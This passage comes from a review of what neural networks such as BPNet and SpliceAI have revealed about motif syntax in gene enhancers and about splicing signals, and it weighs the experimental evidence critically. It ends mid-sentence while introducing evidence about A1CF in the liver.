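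Nanog's spacing preferences also peaked about every 10.5 bases. DNA makes one full turn in about that length, so two motifs 21 bases apart lie on the same side of the helix, while motifs 26 bases apart lie on nearly opposite sides. The same period appeared in the attribution scores around Nanog motifs and in the distances across the genome between Nanog motifs, and between Nanog motifs and those of Sox2 and Zic3. It also appeared in the measured binding signal, which was higher on average when two motifs had a preferred spacing. This last result is the strongest because the signal doesn't come from the network, although the team used the network to locate the motifs.

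Comparing the Nanog pattern with a database would not have revealed the period, because part of the periodic pattern consists of flanking As and Ts that are no more common than expected but contribute strongly to the prediction when present. They appear in the contribution weight matrix but not in the frequency matrix, which researchers normally compare with databases. BPNet also did not learn the combined Sox2–Nanog motif from the earlier report. Grading the network by how many published motifs it recovered would count this as a failure, but the new binding data showed no sign that either protein used the combined motif.

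The laboratory test used a single enhancer in mouse stem cells, with a Sox2 motif and, 122 bases further on, a Nanog motif. The team changed two bases in one motif or the other, grew three separate cell lines for each edit and measured binding again.

| Edit | Effect on Sox2 binding | Effect on Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Two bases in the Sox2 motif | Footprint lost | Almost lost near the Sox2 motif, reduced at the Nanog motif |
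| Two bases in the Nanog motif | No noticeable change | Footprint lost, reduced nearby |

All four outcomes agreed with the network's predictions, and they are good evidence that Sox2 helps Nanog and not the reverse, at least in this enhancer. They are much weaker evidence for the 10.5-base period, because neither edit moved a motif. A direct test would shift the Sox2 motif by about five bases, to the other side of the helix, and then by another five.

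### The same spacing without a network

A year later, a much simpler method found the period too. The program that Delos Santos, Duttke and colleagues (2022) describe in *MEPP* needs only a set of equally long sequences, a measurement for each one and a list of known motifs. For the Nanog analysis, the researchers took more than three million stretches of the mouse genome, each centred on a Nanog motif, and gave each a score for how strongly Nanog bound there. They left out stretches that consisted largely of repeats. At every position around the Nanog motif, the program then calculated the correlation between Nanog binding (y) and the strength of a Sox2 motif at that position (x), controlling for the sequence's share of G and C (z):

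r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

The control matters because composition can produce a correlation by itself. If x and y each had a correlation of 0.3 with z, controlling for z would shrink a raw correlation of 0.10 between them to 0.01.

The correlation rose and fell with a period of about 10 bases. This pattern was less clear in a count of the Sox2 motifs at each position, so the period has more to do with where a Sox2 motif helps Nanog than with where Sox2 motifs occur.

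This is valuable support because MEPP has no trained weights, so the period can't be an artefact of BPNet, and because the binding data came from different ChIP-seq experiments. It also means neural networks deserve less credit, since a correlation was enough to find the rule. But Delos Santos and colleagues already knew about the machine-learning results, and their program tests only the motifs and anchor points that a user supplies. BPNet found the period before anyone thought to look for it in these proteins, though biologists had long suspected that the turn of the helix might matter for some of them.

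### Paired and partnered motifs in the Hippo pathway

The Hippo pathway is a chain of signals through which cells respond to crowding. When it is inactive, the protein YAP1 enters the nucleus and attaches to TEAD4, a transcription factor already known to bind a short motif. In *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*, Dalal, McAnany and colleagues (2025) mapped where these two proteins and three others bind in mouse trophoblast stem cells, which resemble the outer layer of the early embryo. They trained BPNet on 187,775 bound regions.

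Besides the usual TEAD4 motif, the network learned a double version with strict spacing. One strong example is GCATTCCCGACATTCCC, in which the two copies of CATTCC start nine bases apart. Researchers had already come across the double motif in the virus SV40, where they did not recognise it because it looked so unlike the single motif, and later in fruit flies and cancer cells. Genomic studies still often failed to report it.

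The network mainly helped locate copies of the double motif more accurately. Dalal and colleagues found that standard motif-finding programs easily miss the motif, though one found it when they chose the right settings. When they searched the genome with the resulting position weight matrix, many of the matching sites had no TEAD4 footprint, whereas the sites they found using BPNet's attribution scores consistently had one. The matrix fails because few copies of the double motif share the same sequence, and the most common versions are not the ones that TEAD4 binds most strongly. BPNet networks trained on human cells also learned the double motif for other members of the TEAD family.

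The team also used the network to ask whether two TEAD4 proteins help each other bind. They inserted the whole double motif into random sequences, then each half separately, and found that predicted binding for the whole was about four times the sum for the two halves. Exceeding the sum is rather weak evidence of cooperation, because independent effects multiply. Two halves that each raised the signal fivefold would together raise it 25-fold, which is 2.5 times their sum. The effect of spacing is better evidence. Removing a single base between the halves lowered the predicted binding, which is hard to explain if the proteins bind independently. Simulations of the molecules also supported cooperation. The two proteins touched most when the spacing was correct, but only briefly and over a small area, so they probably pair up on the DNA and not beforehand. Dalal and colleagues warn that such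 simulations capture only a snapshot of what the molecules might do.

In a reporter experiment, which measures how strongly a piece of DNA drives a test gene, replacing the single motif in one enhancer with a strong double motif raised activity more than eightfold. A weak double motif raised it about 1.9-fold, although the network had predicted less TEAD4 binding than for the single motif. Predicting binding correctly therefore does not always mean predicting activity correctly. The team also inserted a strong double motif beside the gene Ezr in the genome of living cells and placed the cells in early mouse embryos. Ezr became more active, but only in edited cells that had joined the embryo's outer layer, where YAP1 is in the nucleus.

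A second finding, about the transcription factor TFAP2C, was newer. Biologists knew that TFAP2C is essential for this cell type, but the network predicted that its motif more than doubles TEAD4 and YAP1 binding when it is close by, with a weaker effect out to about 150 bases. The single TEAD4 motif had a much smaller effect on TFAP2C binding. The network also predicted that the motifs of CDX2 and GATA3, which are just as important for the cells' identity, have little influence on YAP1 binding, though a researcher picking likely partners from the literature would probably have included both.

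In an enhancer near the gene Rin3, the team increased the distance between the TFAP2C and TEAD4 motifs from 20 to 60 bases, and activity in the reporter experiment fell. In two other enhancers they moved the motifs closer together, and activity rose. They then made the Rin3 change in the cells' own genome. TEAD4 binding fell there, as did two signs of an active enhancer, while other enhancers stayed the same. The Nanog period has not yet been tested by moving motifs in this way.

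### Repeats beside a motif

The flanking sequence can affect binding even if it contains no second motif. Short tandem repeats are runs in which a unit of a few bases repeats many times, such as CACACACA. Biologists knew that these repeats are common in regulatory DNA and that they alter gene activity, but not how. Horton, Alexandari and colleagues (2023), in *Short tandem repeats bind transcription factors to tune eukaryotic gene expression*, found that the part of a transcription factor that grips DNA also binds the repeats directly. In test-tube measurements, repeats changed how tightly a transcription factor bound by about 70-fold. At room temperature that corresponds to an energy difference of

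RT × ln(70) ≈ 0.59 × 4.25 ≈ 2.5 kilocalories per mole

This is more than the effect of many mutations in the motif itself.

Their explanation is that many weak interactions add up. A protein has a small chance of binding at each position i in the flank, proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/RT), where Eᵢ is the binding energy there. If an ordinary flank has one position that binds the protein weakly and a repeat has 20, because the same few bases keep recurring, the protein spends about 20 times as long on the repeat, even though no single position in it is a good site. With more protein nearby, the motif fills faster.

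The researchers then compared these test-tube measurements with predictions for repeats from networks trained on binding in living cells, and the two agreed. The BPNet studies worked in the opposite order, with the network first and the experiment second, but the agreement here still makes it unlikely that a fault in either kind of experiment explains the results.

The size and direction of the effect probably depend on the protein. *Selective association of short tandem repeats with DNA-binding domains* reports that repeats with units of two to five bases had substantial effects on four transcription factors measured in living yeast cells, and that these effects differed between factors.

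This result should make researchers more careful about which patterns they filter out. Tandem repeats are low-complexity sequence, which the HDMA team and others treat as a sign that a network has learned noise. They are often right, but a network that relies on a CA repeat beside a motif may have learned something true about the protein, and motif databases have no entry that would confirm it.

### Identical motifs with unequal effects

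If spacing and flanks matter, two copies of the same motif can have different effects. *DeepSTARR predicts enhancer activity from DNA sequence* (de Almeida, Reiter and colleagues, 2022) examined this in fruit fly cells, using data from STARR-seq, a reporter method that measures thousands of enhancers at once. According to *EvoAug*, a later paper that uses the same data, the network takes in 249 bases and predicts the sequence's activity with two types of promoter, one typical of developmental genes and one typical of housekeeping genes, which nearly all cells use.

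DeepSTARR learned the motifs of relevant transcription factors, and the importance it predicted for each copy of a motif depended on the flanking bases and the distance to other motifs. To test these rules, de Almeida and colleagues measured the activity of more than 40,000 enhancers, both natural and mutated. The results supported the rules in flies, and the team found that similar rules hold in human enhancers. They also used the network to design artificial enhancers that worked in cells. A test on this scale gives a much better idea of whether a rule holds in general than editing a handful of sites does, but a reporter experiment takes each enhancer out of its natural place in the genome.

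*Enhancers display constrained sequence flexibility and context-specific modulation of motif function* reports follow-up experiments from the same laboratory that didn't depend on a network's predictions. The researchers pasted eight important motifs into 763 positions in 496 enhancers. Each motif had its own strength, but the flanking sequence, the other motifs present and the distances between them changed it so much that some motifs did not work in some positions. The team also tested all 65,536 possible eight-base sequences. Hundreds of them, at most about 1.5% of the total, could replace an important motif.

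*Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (Weilert, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) examines weak motifs, which match the database entry poorly, in mouse embryonic stem cells. Biologists knew that such motifs can be vital in development, but had no reliable way to tell the ones that matter from chance matches.

The team trained ChromBPNet on chromatin accessibility and BPNet on binding data from the same 154,827 regions. They then scored each motif in isolation, by its global importance in random sequences, and in context, by the predicted loss when they mutated it where it naturally occurs. The two scores should be similar if a motif acts alone. Strong copies of the Oct4-Sox2 motif had an effect about 35% greater in context than in isolation, and weak copies had an effect about three times as great. The Sox2 motif's effect was, on average,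 more than ten times as great in context as in isolation.

The best predictor of a weak motif's effect was its distance from the strongest motif in the region. Pairs of motifs that open chromatin reinforced each other when they were up to about 200 bases apart, and most strongly at less than 70. The team thinks the proteins that bind these motifs cooperate to remove the same nucleosome, which would explain why the exact spacing matters so little.

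Weilert and colleagues tested this at an enhancer called Akr1cl, which has two Sox2 motifs with the same sequence, one close to other motifs and one further away. Mutating the distant copy reduced accessibility slightly, and Sox2 still bound the other copy. Mutating the copy with close neighbours reduced accessibility more than threefold, and Sox2 also stopped binding the distant copy, although its sequence was intact. No position weight matrix could have predicted this difference, since the two motifs are identical.

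They also tested the enhancer in which Avsec and colleagues had edited the Sox2 and Nanog motifs. It contains a weak Oct4-Sox2 motif as well, and changing two of that motif's bases significantly reduced accessibility. In both enhancers, the measured changes differed slightly in size from the predictions.

Some of the evidence came from an experiment in which other researchers, for a different purpose, had gradually removed Oct4 from stem cells over 15 hours. Regions where an Oct4-Sox2 motif had Klf4 and Sox2 motifs nearby lost accessibility faster than regions where it had no such neighbors. The team's mathematical model of nucleosome removal, built beforehand, had predicted this difference.

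In this study, the accessibility network learned the Oct4-Sox2, Sox2, Klf4 and Zic3 motifs but not Nanog's, although Nanog binds many of the same regions and the binding network learned its motif easily. Earlier experiments had found that destroying Nanog changes accessibility relatively little, so the omission was probably correct, even though it would count as a failure in a tally of recovered motifs.

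### How much of this was new?

Few of these discoveries were new motifs. The firmest new findings are rules about motifs already in databases or the literature: Sox2 helps Nanog bind but Nanog does not help Sox2, TFAP2C helps TEAD4 from a distance, and the sequence around a Sox2 motif can determine whether Sox2 binds it at all. A researcher who had only used Tomtom to compare the networks' motifs with databases would have found familiar motifs and concluded that the networks had learned nothing new.

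Two networks can have similar match rates even if only one of them has such rules. ExplaiNN, whose separate units cannot combine different motifs, recovered about as many motif types as a conventional network. Novakovsky and colleagues then trained it on the DeepSTARR data and ran a spacing experiment on three fly motifs, Dref, Ohler1 and Ohler6. DeepSTARR predicted extra activity when two different motifs were close together, but ExplaiNN's predictions were no different from those for GGGCT, a meaningless sequence used as a negative control.

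Both networks predicted that two copies of the same motif would cooperate for Dref and Ohler6, but their predictions for Ohler1 differed. A spacing rule extracted from one network may therefore reflect that network's design, so it is worth checking in a different kind of network before anyone edits a genome.

Researchers also seriously dispute how important syntax is in general. In *Sequence determinants of human gene regulatory elements*, Sahu, Hartonen and colleagues measured the activity of DNA sequences that together covered about 100 times the sequence space of the human genome. Machine-learning models trained on the results indicated that transcription factors mostly act additively, with only weak rules about their arrangement, and that most enhancers do not seem to need specific contacts between particular transcription factors.

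The studies disagree less than they seem to. Soft syntax does not require specific contacts between proteins. Dalal and colleagues think that TFAP2C acts on TEAD4 through nucleosomes, and Weilert and colleagues propose something similar for weak motifs. The studies also measured different things, and a rule about which protein binds where can have only a modest effect on the output of a test gene. Finally, effects can be mostly additive, with strong exceptions such as the double TEAD4 motif.

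The laboratory tests of BPNet's rules covered only a few enhancers, which the researchers chose because the network made an interesting prediction there, so we can infer little from them about how much of gene regulation the rules explain. Much of the evidence also involves Julia Zeitlinger, whose laboratory took part in the BPNet, Hippo and weak-motif studies and who is an author of the tandem-repeat study. The main outside support comes from MEPP and DeepSTARR, and of the two only MEPP examined one of BPNet's own rules. The evidence that syntax exists is strong, and I don't expect that conclusion to be overturned, but the typical size of its effect remains uncertain.

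## What have networks revealed about splicing?

It is easier to check a network against known biology for splicing than for enhancers. Genome annotation records the boundaries of most human exons to the exact base, and biologists have studied for decades how the cell finds them. A network that predicts splice sites well should rely on the signals biologists have described, and any other signal it relies on may be one they haven't discovered.

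### The signals a network should recover

The spliceosome, a large assembly of proteins and RNA, cuts out introns and joins exons. Each intron starts at a donor site (the 5′ splice site), usually with GT, and ends at an acceptor site (the 3′ splice site), usually with AG. The GT and AG are the most constant parts of longer motifs. Models of splicing commonly treat the donor motif as nine bases, three in the exon and six in the intron, and the acceptor motif as 23 bases, 20 of them in the intron. Much of the acceptor motif is the pyrimidine-rich tract, a run of mostly C and T just before the AG.

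The branch point is an A inside the intron that attacks the donor site in the first chemical step of splicing, which frees the preceding exon and ties the intron into a loop. *Predicting human splicing branchpoints by combining sequence-derived features and multi-label learning methods* puts 99% of mapped human branch points between 11 and 50 bases before the acceptor site. *A heuristic model for computational prediction of human branch point sequence* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes how the protein SF1 first recognises a seven-base sequence around this A, and then U2, a complex of RNA and protein, displaces SF1 and binds there. That sequence varies a great deal in mammals, and *Genome-Wide Association between Branch Point Properties and Alternative Splicing* (Corvelo, Hallegger and colleagues, 2010) notes that many genome-wide studies of splicing left branch points out for this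 reason, though splicing can't happen without them.

These core signals are not enough to locate splice sites. McCue and Burge (2024), in *An interpretable model of pre-mRNA splicing for animal and plant genes*, predicted human splice sites from the donor and acceptor motifs alone, with an F1 score of 23%. (F1 combines the share of real sites that a model finds with the share of its predictions that are right.) Much of the missing information lies in short regulatory elements, where proteins bind and help or hinder the spliceosome nearby. SR proteins, named for stretches rich in serine (S) and arginine (R), usually make the cell include an exon when they bind inside it, while hnRNP proteins usually make the cell skip it. An element that promotes splicing when it is in an exon often suppresses splicing when it is in an intron, and vice versa.

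McCue and Burge gave every six-base sequence one score for its effect in exons and another for its effect in introns. Adding up the scores within 80 bases of each candidate site raised F1 to 51%. F1 reached 69% when the model also had to pair each donor with an acceptor and accounted for typical exon and intron lengths.

Early networks recovered some of this known biology. In *Deep Splicing Code*, Louadi, Oubounyt and colleagues (2019) trained networks to distinguish exons that cells always include from exons that they sometimes skip, using the 70 bases on each side of both exon boundaries. They converted the first-layer filters to motifs and used Tomtom to compare these with known motifs. The best matches were to the splicing proteins PTBP1, U2AF2, PCBP2 and TIA1, with p-values from 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁵. All four proteins bind RNA rich in C or U, so the four filters may largely be detecting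 variants of the pyrimidine-rich tract, and the matches count as fewer than four separate findings.

Louadi and colleagues trained another network to recognise exons with an alternative acceptor site. Every training example, positive or negative, had a real acceptor at its centre, yet one filter learned the acceptor motif. They conclude that the filter detects competing sites nearby. It may, but it could also be responding to the strength of the central site, since alternative exons tend to have weaker sites. The filter's match to the acceptor motif is consistent with both explanations.

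For the branch point, a network has been most useful for locating sites. Experiments had mapped branch points with high confidence for only 18% of human acceptor sites when Paggi and Bejerano (2018), in *A sequence-based, deep learning model accurately predicts RNA splicing branchpoints*, trained a network to predict the rest. It found a correct branch point for at least 75% of acceptor sites. Aligning the many additional examples revealed an unfamiliar preference in the bases upstream of the branch point, which would let the intron pair with a longer stretch of the RNA in U2. Because the network chose the sites, its biases could have created or exaggerated this pattern. Some evidence against this is that the preference was strongest at branch points that lack the usual U two bases before the A, where extra pairing would help most.

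### What SpliceAI relies on

SpliceAI, which a team at Illumina published in 2019, is the best-known predictor of splice sites. For each base in a gene, it takes in 5,000 bases on either side and gives the probabilities that the base is a donor site, an acceptor site or neither. *Predicting splicing from primary sequence with deep learning* (Jaganathan, 2020) reports a top-k accuracy of 95%. This is the share of the k highest-scoring positions that are real splice sites, where k is the total number of real splice sites.

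Exons mostly encode protein, so a network could predict splicing partly by recognising protein-coding sequence, which the spliceosome doesn't use. The team therefore tested SpliceAI on long RNAs that encode no protein, and it still reached 84%. They also tested it on mutations, which were not part of its training. In 28 people with autism who each had a new mutation that SpliceAI predicted would alter splicing, RNA sequencing found the abnormal splicing in 21. Jaganathan regards such tests as the strongest evidence that the network has learned real biology, because a shortcut that works on annotated genes should fail when a single base changes. He also warns that the tests don't rule out the network's use of irrelevant features.

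In silico mutagenesis mostly finds known splicing signals. Chao, Mao and colleagues, in *OpenSpliceAI provides an efficient modular implementation of SpliceAI*, rebuilt and retrained SpliceAI and mutated every base within 80 bases of 100 donor and 100 acceptor sites. In both the original and retrained networks, the largest effects were in the splice site motifs, and changing a base in the pyrimidine-rich tract to A or G weakened acceptors. The average effects in the two networks correlated at 0.996 for donors and 0.997 for acceptors.

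Those averages capture signals at a fixed distance from the splice site well, but not signals whose distance varies. An SR protein's binding site might lie 20 bases into one exon and 60 into another, so averaging by position would obscure its effect. The two networks' mutation effects agreed less well for individual splice sites, with a median correlation of 0.857.

Chao and colleagues also trained versions on less of the surrounding sequence. Going from 80 flanking bases to 400 (200 on each side) raised accuracy by 62% for donors and 74% for acceptors. Each later fivefold increase, to 2,000 and then to 10,000, added only 3% or 4%. Most of the useful information therefore lies close to the splice site. A newer network, *Splam*, uses a 400-base window around each site and reaches 96% accuracy, and its paper reports that it consistently outperforms SpliceAI. Splam also differs from SpliceAI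 in being trained on donors and acceptors in pairs, as the spliceosome handles them. The distant sequence may help SpliceAI mainly by letting it take the partner site into account.

Chao and colleagues also found that one of SpliceAI's correct predictions depended on an artefact of its training data, in which blanks replaced the sequence beyond each gene's ends. The network correctly predicted the first donor site of CFTR, the gene mutated in cystic fibrosis, when blanks preceded the gene. When the researchers substituted the real DNA, the signal nearly disappeared.

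Researchers disagree about whether SpliceAI uses the regulatory elements that SR and hnRNP proteins bind. McCue and Burge cite a mutational scan of hundreds of regions that found the core motifs but no enrichment for known regulatory ones. In *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model*, Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that mutations at predicted protein-binding sites changed SpliceAI's output no more than mutations elsewhere. McCue and Burge also co-wrote that paper. Barbosa, however, ran large-scale ablation experiments, which remove sequence elements from the input, and concluded in a thesis on interpreting splicing networks that SpliceAI does use the motifs of RNA-binding proteins.

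The results may be compatible. Changing single bases can miss redundant elements, and removing whole elements should reveal more. Many predicted binding sites also do nothing in cells, so averaging over all of them would dilute a real effect. Barbosa's result is therefore more persuasive on whether SpliceAI uses these motifs at all, but it does not establish how much of the model's accuracy depends on them.

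### Three hundred thousand random exons

Real exons make it hard to settle such questions because they differ in their splice sites and introns as well as in their own sequence, most of them also encode protein, and the genome contains a limited number of them. Liao, Sudarshan and Regev (2023), in *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning*, avoided these problems by making their own exons. They took a small gene with three exons and filled the middle one with 70 random bases, producing more than 300,000 versions that were otherwise the same. They gave the middle exon weak splice sites, which should increase the influence of its own sequence on whether the cell includes it.

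The team put the whole collection into HeLa cells, a standard human cancer cell line, and sequenced the resulting RNA. A cell that skips the middle exon also discards the sequence that identifies the version, so each copy carried a matching 20-base barcode at the end of the third exon. For each version, the team calculated the share of RNA that included the exon:

inclusion = inclusion reads / (inclusion reads + skipping reads)

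They then built a network whose every step has a readable meaning:

1. Forty short filters, each six bases long, scan the exon. Twenty can only favour inclusion and twenty can only favour skipping.
2. Sixteen long filters, each 30 bases long and divided in the same way, scan the sequence together with a standard program's prediction of how the RNA folds.
3. An adjustment for position raises or lowers each filter's output along the exon, and a further function turns the result into a positive number called its strength.
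4. The network adds up the strengths on each side and converts the difference into a prediction:

predicted inclusion = g(total inclusion strength − total skipping strength)

Here g is a learned curve with values between 0 and 1. Suppose it is the logistic curve, g(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). An exon with inclusion strength 5 and skipping strength 8 has a difference of −3 and a predicted inclusion of 5%. Removing a skipping feature of strength 4 raises the difference to 1 and the prediction to 73%. In a second exon with inclusion strength 12 and the same skipping strength, removing the same feature would only raise the prediction from 98% to almost 100%. An experiment would detect the feature easily in the first exon and hardly at all in the second, even though it is equally strong in both.

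Liao and colleagues trained the short filters first, so that the long ones would not learn motifs that a short filter could represent. A penalty on the total strength led the network to use few features for each exon. Despite these constraints, the network predicted about as accurately as two conventional neural networks trained on the same data.

Many of the filters matched known binding motifs. Those favouring inclusion matched motifs for SR proteins, and those favouring skipping matched motifs for hnRNP proteins. The design fixed in advance whether each filter favoured inclusion or skipping, but the network learned from the data which sequence each filter detected, so this agreement with known biology is a good positive control. The network added to the textbook account by quantifying each motif's strength and how that strength changes along the exon.

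The filter list was short, whereas earlier studies had suggested that hundreds of sequence features combine to determine splicing. The difference comes partly from the method, because the penalty favors short lists and the team merged similar filters before displaying them. A short list is still enough to predict these exons well, though the cell may use more features than prediction requires.

### Stem loops and stretches without G

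Two kinds of long filter favoured skipping and matched nothing familiar. One kind detected short stem loops, which form when a stretch of RNA folds back and pairs with a nearby stretch, leaving a loop between them. The stems were five to seven base pairs long and rich in G and C. The other kind detected long stretches with few Gs.

Both reappeared when Liao and colleagues retrained the network from different random starts and with different divisions of the data. That rules out an accident of training but not a laboratory fault. The enzymes that copy and amplify RNA for sequencing were an obvious candidate, because they can work poorly on strongly folded or unusually unstructured stretches.

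Liao and colleagues checked this using the read counts. Suppose an exon would normally give 100 inclusion reads and 100 skipping reads. If an enzyme fails on half of the RNAs that contain the exon, the counts become 50 and 100, and inclusion appears to fall to a third. If the cell skips the exon more often, the counts become about 67 and 133, which also gives a third. The skipping reads rise only in the second case, because the enzyme's failure doesn't affect RNA that lacks the exon. Liao and colleagues found the second pattern for both features.

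For stem loops, they then used paired mutations. Changing one base on one side of the stem breaks a base pair, and changing its partner to match restores the pair with different letters. For each exon they compared four versions:

| Version | Stem | Measured inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original exon | Intact | Low |
| Upstream base changed | Broken | Much higher |
| Downstream base changed | Broken | Much higher |
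| Both changed | Restored | About the same as the original |

In the last row, the effect disappeared when the two changes together let the stem form again. If the cell were responding to the sequence itself, two changes should have at least as much effect as one. The team repeated the test in four more exons, and in all five the single changes increased inclusion while the double change had little effect.

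The evidence for the G-poor stretches is weaker. The team changed one C in the middle of the stretch to a G, and inclusion rose in all four exons they tried. But the new G could have created a binding site for a protein that promotes inclusion. The team made this less likely by choosing exons in which the mutation barely altered the other filters' strengths, though that check covers only features the network learned. A useful control would be to change the same C to an A or a U, which should leave inclusion low if the lack of G is what matters.

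Nine successes in nine exons is a strong result within the limits of what was tested. For the stem loops, the team picked exons in the top percentile of filter strength, where an effect was most likely to show. Even among exons like those, five successes out of five would happen 5% of the time if the true success rate were 55%, as would four out of four if it were 47%. The tests also provide little evidence about exons where the network assigns the features a more modest strength, a limitation shared by other tests of top-scoring candidates.

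The finding about stems is only partly new. Biologists already knew that RNA folding can affect splicing, which is why folding was among the network's inputs. They didn't know that a short, GC-rich stem in an exon promotes skipping as a general rule, with a strength that can be estimated. Liao and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the effect of G-poor stretches. They don't know the mechanism in either case, but suggest that an unidentified protein might recognise the features, or that folded and unfolded RNA might change the physical distance between the two splice sites.

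The network predicted other groups' measurements well after a single correction for each dataset, even though they came from different exons, introns and cell lines. That supports the overall scheme more than the two unfamiliar features, since a network can do well on average while one filter is wrong. The two later models of whole genes in this section cannot confirm or rule out these features. McCue and Burge left out RNA folding and scored only six-base sequences, so their model cannot represent a 30-base stretch, and Gupta and colleagues restricted theirs to known protein motifs. The direct evidence for both features therefore comes from one artificial gene in one cell line.

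### Does building in known biology make the check circular?

Liao and colleagues built general knowledge into their network, such as the usual length of a motif, but let it learn the motifs themselves in training. Gupta and colleagues built in much more. Their Sparse Adjusted Motif model has three parts. The first scores the core donor and acceptor motifs, and the second marks where 79 known human RNA-binding proteins are likely to bind. The third, called the aggregator, predicts the splice sites from only these two outputs.

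The binding motifs came from a test-tube experiment called RNA Bind-n-Seq, and training cannot change them in the basic version of the model. Finding the motif of the SR-related protein TRA2A inside this model is therefore not a discovery, because the team put it there. How well the motifs predict splicing and what effect the model assigns to each protein could still be informative, but only if the aggregator uses the signals to tell where each motif occurs. With 79 detailed signals at every base, it could instead work out the original sequence and learn its own rules, as SpliceAI does, and the protein names would then be meaningless.

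To prevent this, the team limited the information that passes through. Each protein may mark at most 0.18% of positions, about one in 560. The information per base is then at most

H/L ≤ M × [H(δ) + δη]

M is the number of proteins (79), δ is the share of positions marked (0.0018), H(δ) is the information in which positions are marked (about 0.019 bits), and η is the information in the score at each mark (about 2 bits). The limit is therefore 79 × (0.019 + 0.0018 × 2), or about 1.8 bits per base, compared with 2 bits per base for a random RNA sequence.

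This is not far below 2 bits, but it is a loose upper bound. A separate network trained to reconstruct the sequence from the marks got 59% of the bases right, equivalent to about 1.2 bits per base. Guessing would get about 25%, so the marks still reveal a good deal of the sequence. The limit prevents a perfect copy and makes hidden rules harder to learn, but not impossible.

Binding in a living cell may differ from binding in a test tube, so another version of the model uses adjusted motifs. For each protein, the fixed motif first selects twice as many sites as the model will use. A small network then raises or lowers each site's score based on 21 bases around it, and the model keeps the best half. If it keeps 1,000 sites for a protein, all of them must be among the fixed motif's top 2,000.

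The table shows top-k accuracy. The first two models' figures come from the team's standard training. The adjusted motifs' figure comes from a quicker procedure that usually lowers accuracy by a point or two. The fixed motifs scored 65.3% under that procedure. SpliceAI's figure comes from Jaganathan and covers the full set of test genes, while Gupta and colleagues used only part of that set.

| Model | Information available | Splice sites correct |
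|---|---|---|
| Core motifs only | 9 bases at donors, 23 at acceptors | 26.5% of donors, 23.5% of acceptors |
| Fixed motifs | Core motifs and 79 protein motifs | 67.2% |
| Adjusted motifs | The same, with adjusted binding scores | 78.6% |
| SpliceAI | 10,000 bases of sequence | 95% |

Some of the jump from about 25% to 67% comes from the aggregator, which also learns how to pair donors with acceptors, and some could come from sequence that leaks through the marks. The jump is therefore weaker support for the 79 motifs than it looks. Running the model with 79 scrambled motifs would show how much of the jump depends on having the right ones.

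The adjusted motifs stayed close to the originals. On the test-tube data behind the fixed motifs, the adjusted versions were on average 0.11% more accurate, ranging from −0.02% to +0.25% over five training runs. Gupta and colleagues found that the patterns of changes in different runs were often, but not always, related. The overall motif for a protein is therefore stable, but a change to a particular base may be due to chance in training.

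To check whether the adjusted marks still meant the same thing, the team also passed them to an aggregator trained only on fixed motifs, and accuracy rose from about 68% to about 71%. That aggregator had never received adjusted marks, so it can't have learned a private code from them, and this gain of a few points probably reflects better-placed binding sites. The rest of the gain appeared only when the two parts had trained together, so some of it may come from information unrelated to the named protein.

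Data not used in training provide stronger evidence for the adjustments. The team used eCLIP, which finds where a protein sits on RNA in living cells, for the 18 proteins with both kinds of data. To estimate how much improvement was possible, they trained motifs directly on eCLIP. The adjusted motifs achieved about half of that improvement in exons and a tenth in introns. They were also better than the fixed motifs at predicting how exons respond when researchers deplete a protein, although both were imperfect.

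The effects that the model assigned to each protein are a fairer comparison with known biology than the motifs, because the effects were not built in. In exons, seven of the eight SR and related proteins favoured splicing, as expected. If each protein were equally likely to favour or suppress splicing, seven or more would favour it about 4% of the time. Of the 15 hnRNP proteins, nine suppressed splicing from exons, three promoted it and three were mixed. By chance, nine or more of the 12 clear cases would be suppressors about 7% of the time, so the hnRNP result is weaker than "broad agreement" suggests.

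The eighth SR protein, SRSF10, suppressed splicing. Gupta and colleagues correctly point out that it is an atypical member of the family, already known to do this, but they looked up the exception after seeing the result. They report the total as 16 or 17 of 23, depending on whether SRSF10 counts as a match.

A model like this can refine what biologists know about a protein on its list. It can suggest where along an exon the protein matters, in which exons, and how its preferences in cells differ from those in a test tube. It cannot find a protein missing from the list, a binding site that the fixed motif scores poorly, or a feature such as a stem loop that isn't one protein's motif. The team also notes that an adjusted motif may keep the original protein's name while drifting towards the preference of a close relative or a blend of several family members.

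McCue and Burge's model is a useful contrast, because it contains no protein motifs. All 4,096 six-base sequences started with a score of zero. Whenever the model predicted a false splice site it lowered the scores of the sequences nearby, and whenever it missed a real one it raised them. Afterwards, 226 of 238 sequences that an earlier study had identified as exonic enhancers had positive scores, and 89 of 103 known silencers had negative ones. (The model isn't a neural network, so such recovery doesn't require one.)

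They then grouped the highest- and lowest-scoring sequences into clusters and compared these with known protein motifs. Of the 20 exonic clusters, 15 had a significant match. As an independent check, they tested whether genetic variants that disrupt the clusters are unusually likely to cause differences in splicing between people. Two of the unmatched exonic clusters passed this test. These two are probably real elements bound by proteins whose motifs nobody has measured yet, and a model limited to 79 known motifs could not have found them. The model seems to lose little accuracy by not relying on known motifs, since its F1 of 69% is close to the fixed motifs' 67%, though the measures and test genes differ.

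### A1CF in the liver

A model that starts from a list of known features can still lead to a discovery about what one of those features does. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that predicts how exon inclusion differs between six mouse tissues. Its inputs were 1,357 hand-compiled features, including known motifs, exon and intron lengths, and evolutionary conservation. Biologists knew many regulators of splicing in the brain but few in the liver.

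Integrated gradients need a baseline, and a baseline of all zeros makes little sense here because no exon has a length of zero. The team tried several alternatives, such as typical exons that every tissue includes. They also replaced the straight path between baseline and exon with paths that stay closer to real data, and added a statistical test for which features matter across a group of exons.

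The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline and path. The researchers grouped related features into 781 sets and looked for those that distinguish exons regulated in the brain. The original method, which uses a zero baseline, found none. Other combinations of baseline and path found between 24 and 621, and a test that declares 621 of 781 sets significant does little to narrow the search. The researchers compared the methods by predictive accuracy and by enrichment for known brain regulators, so the brain result is partly circular. The liver result is more informative because the liver was a separate question.

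In the liver, one of the significant features was an A- and U-rich motif. Tomtom matched it to A1CF, a protein that biologists knew mainly for its part in RNA editing, the chemical alteration of single bases in RNA. It belongs to the hnRNP family, so a role in splicing was plausible. The team then gathered evidence from outside the network:

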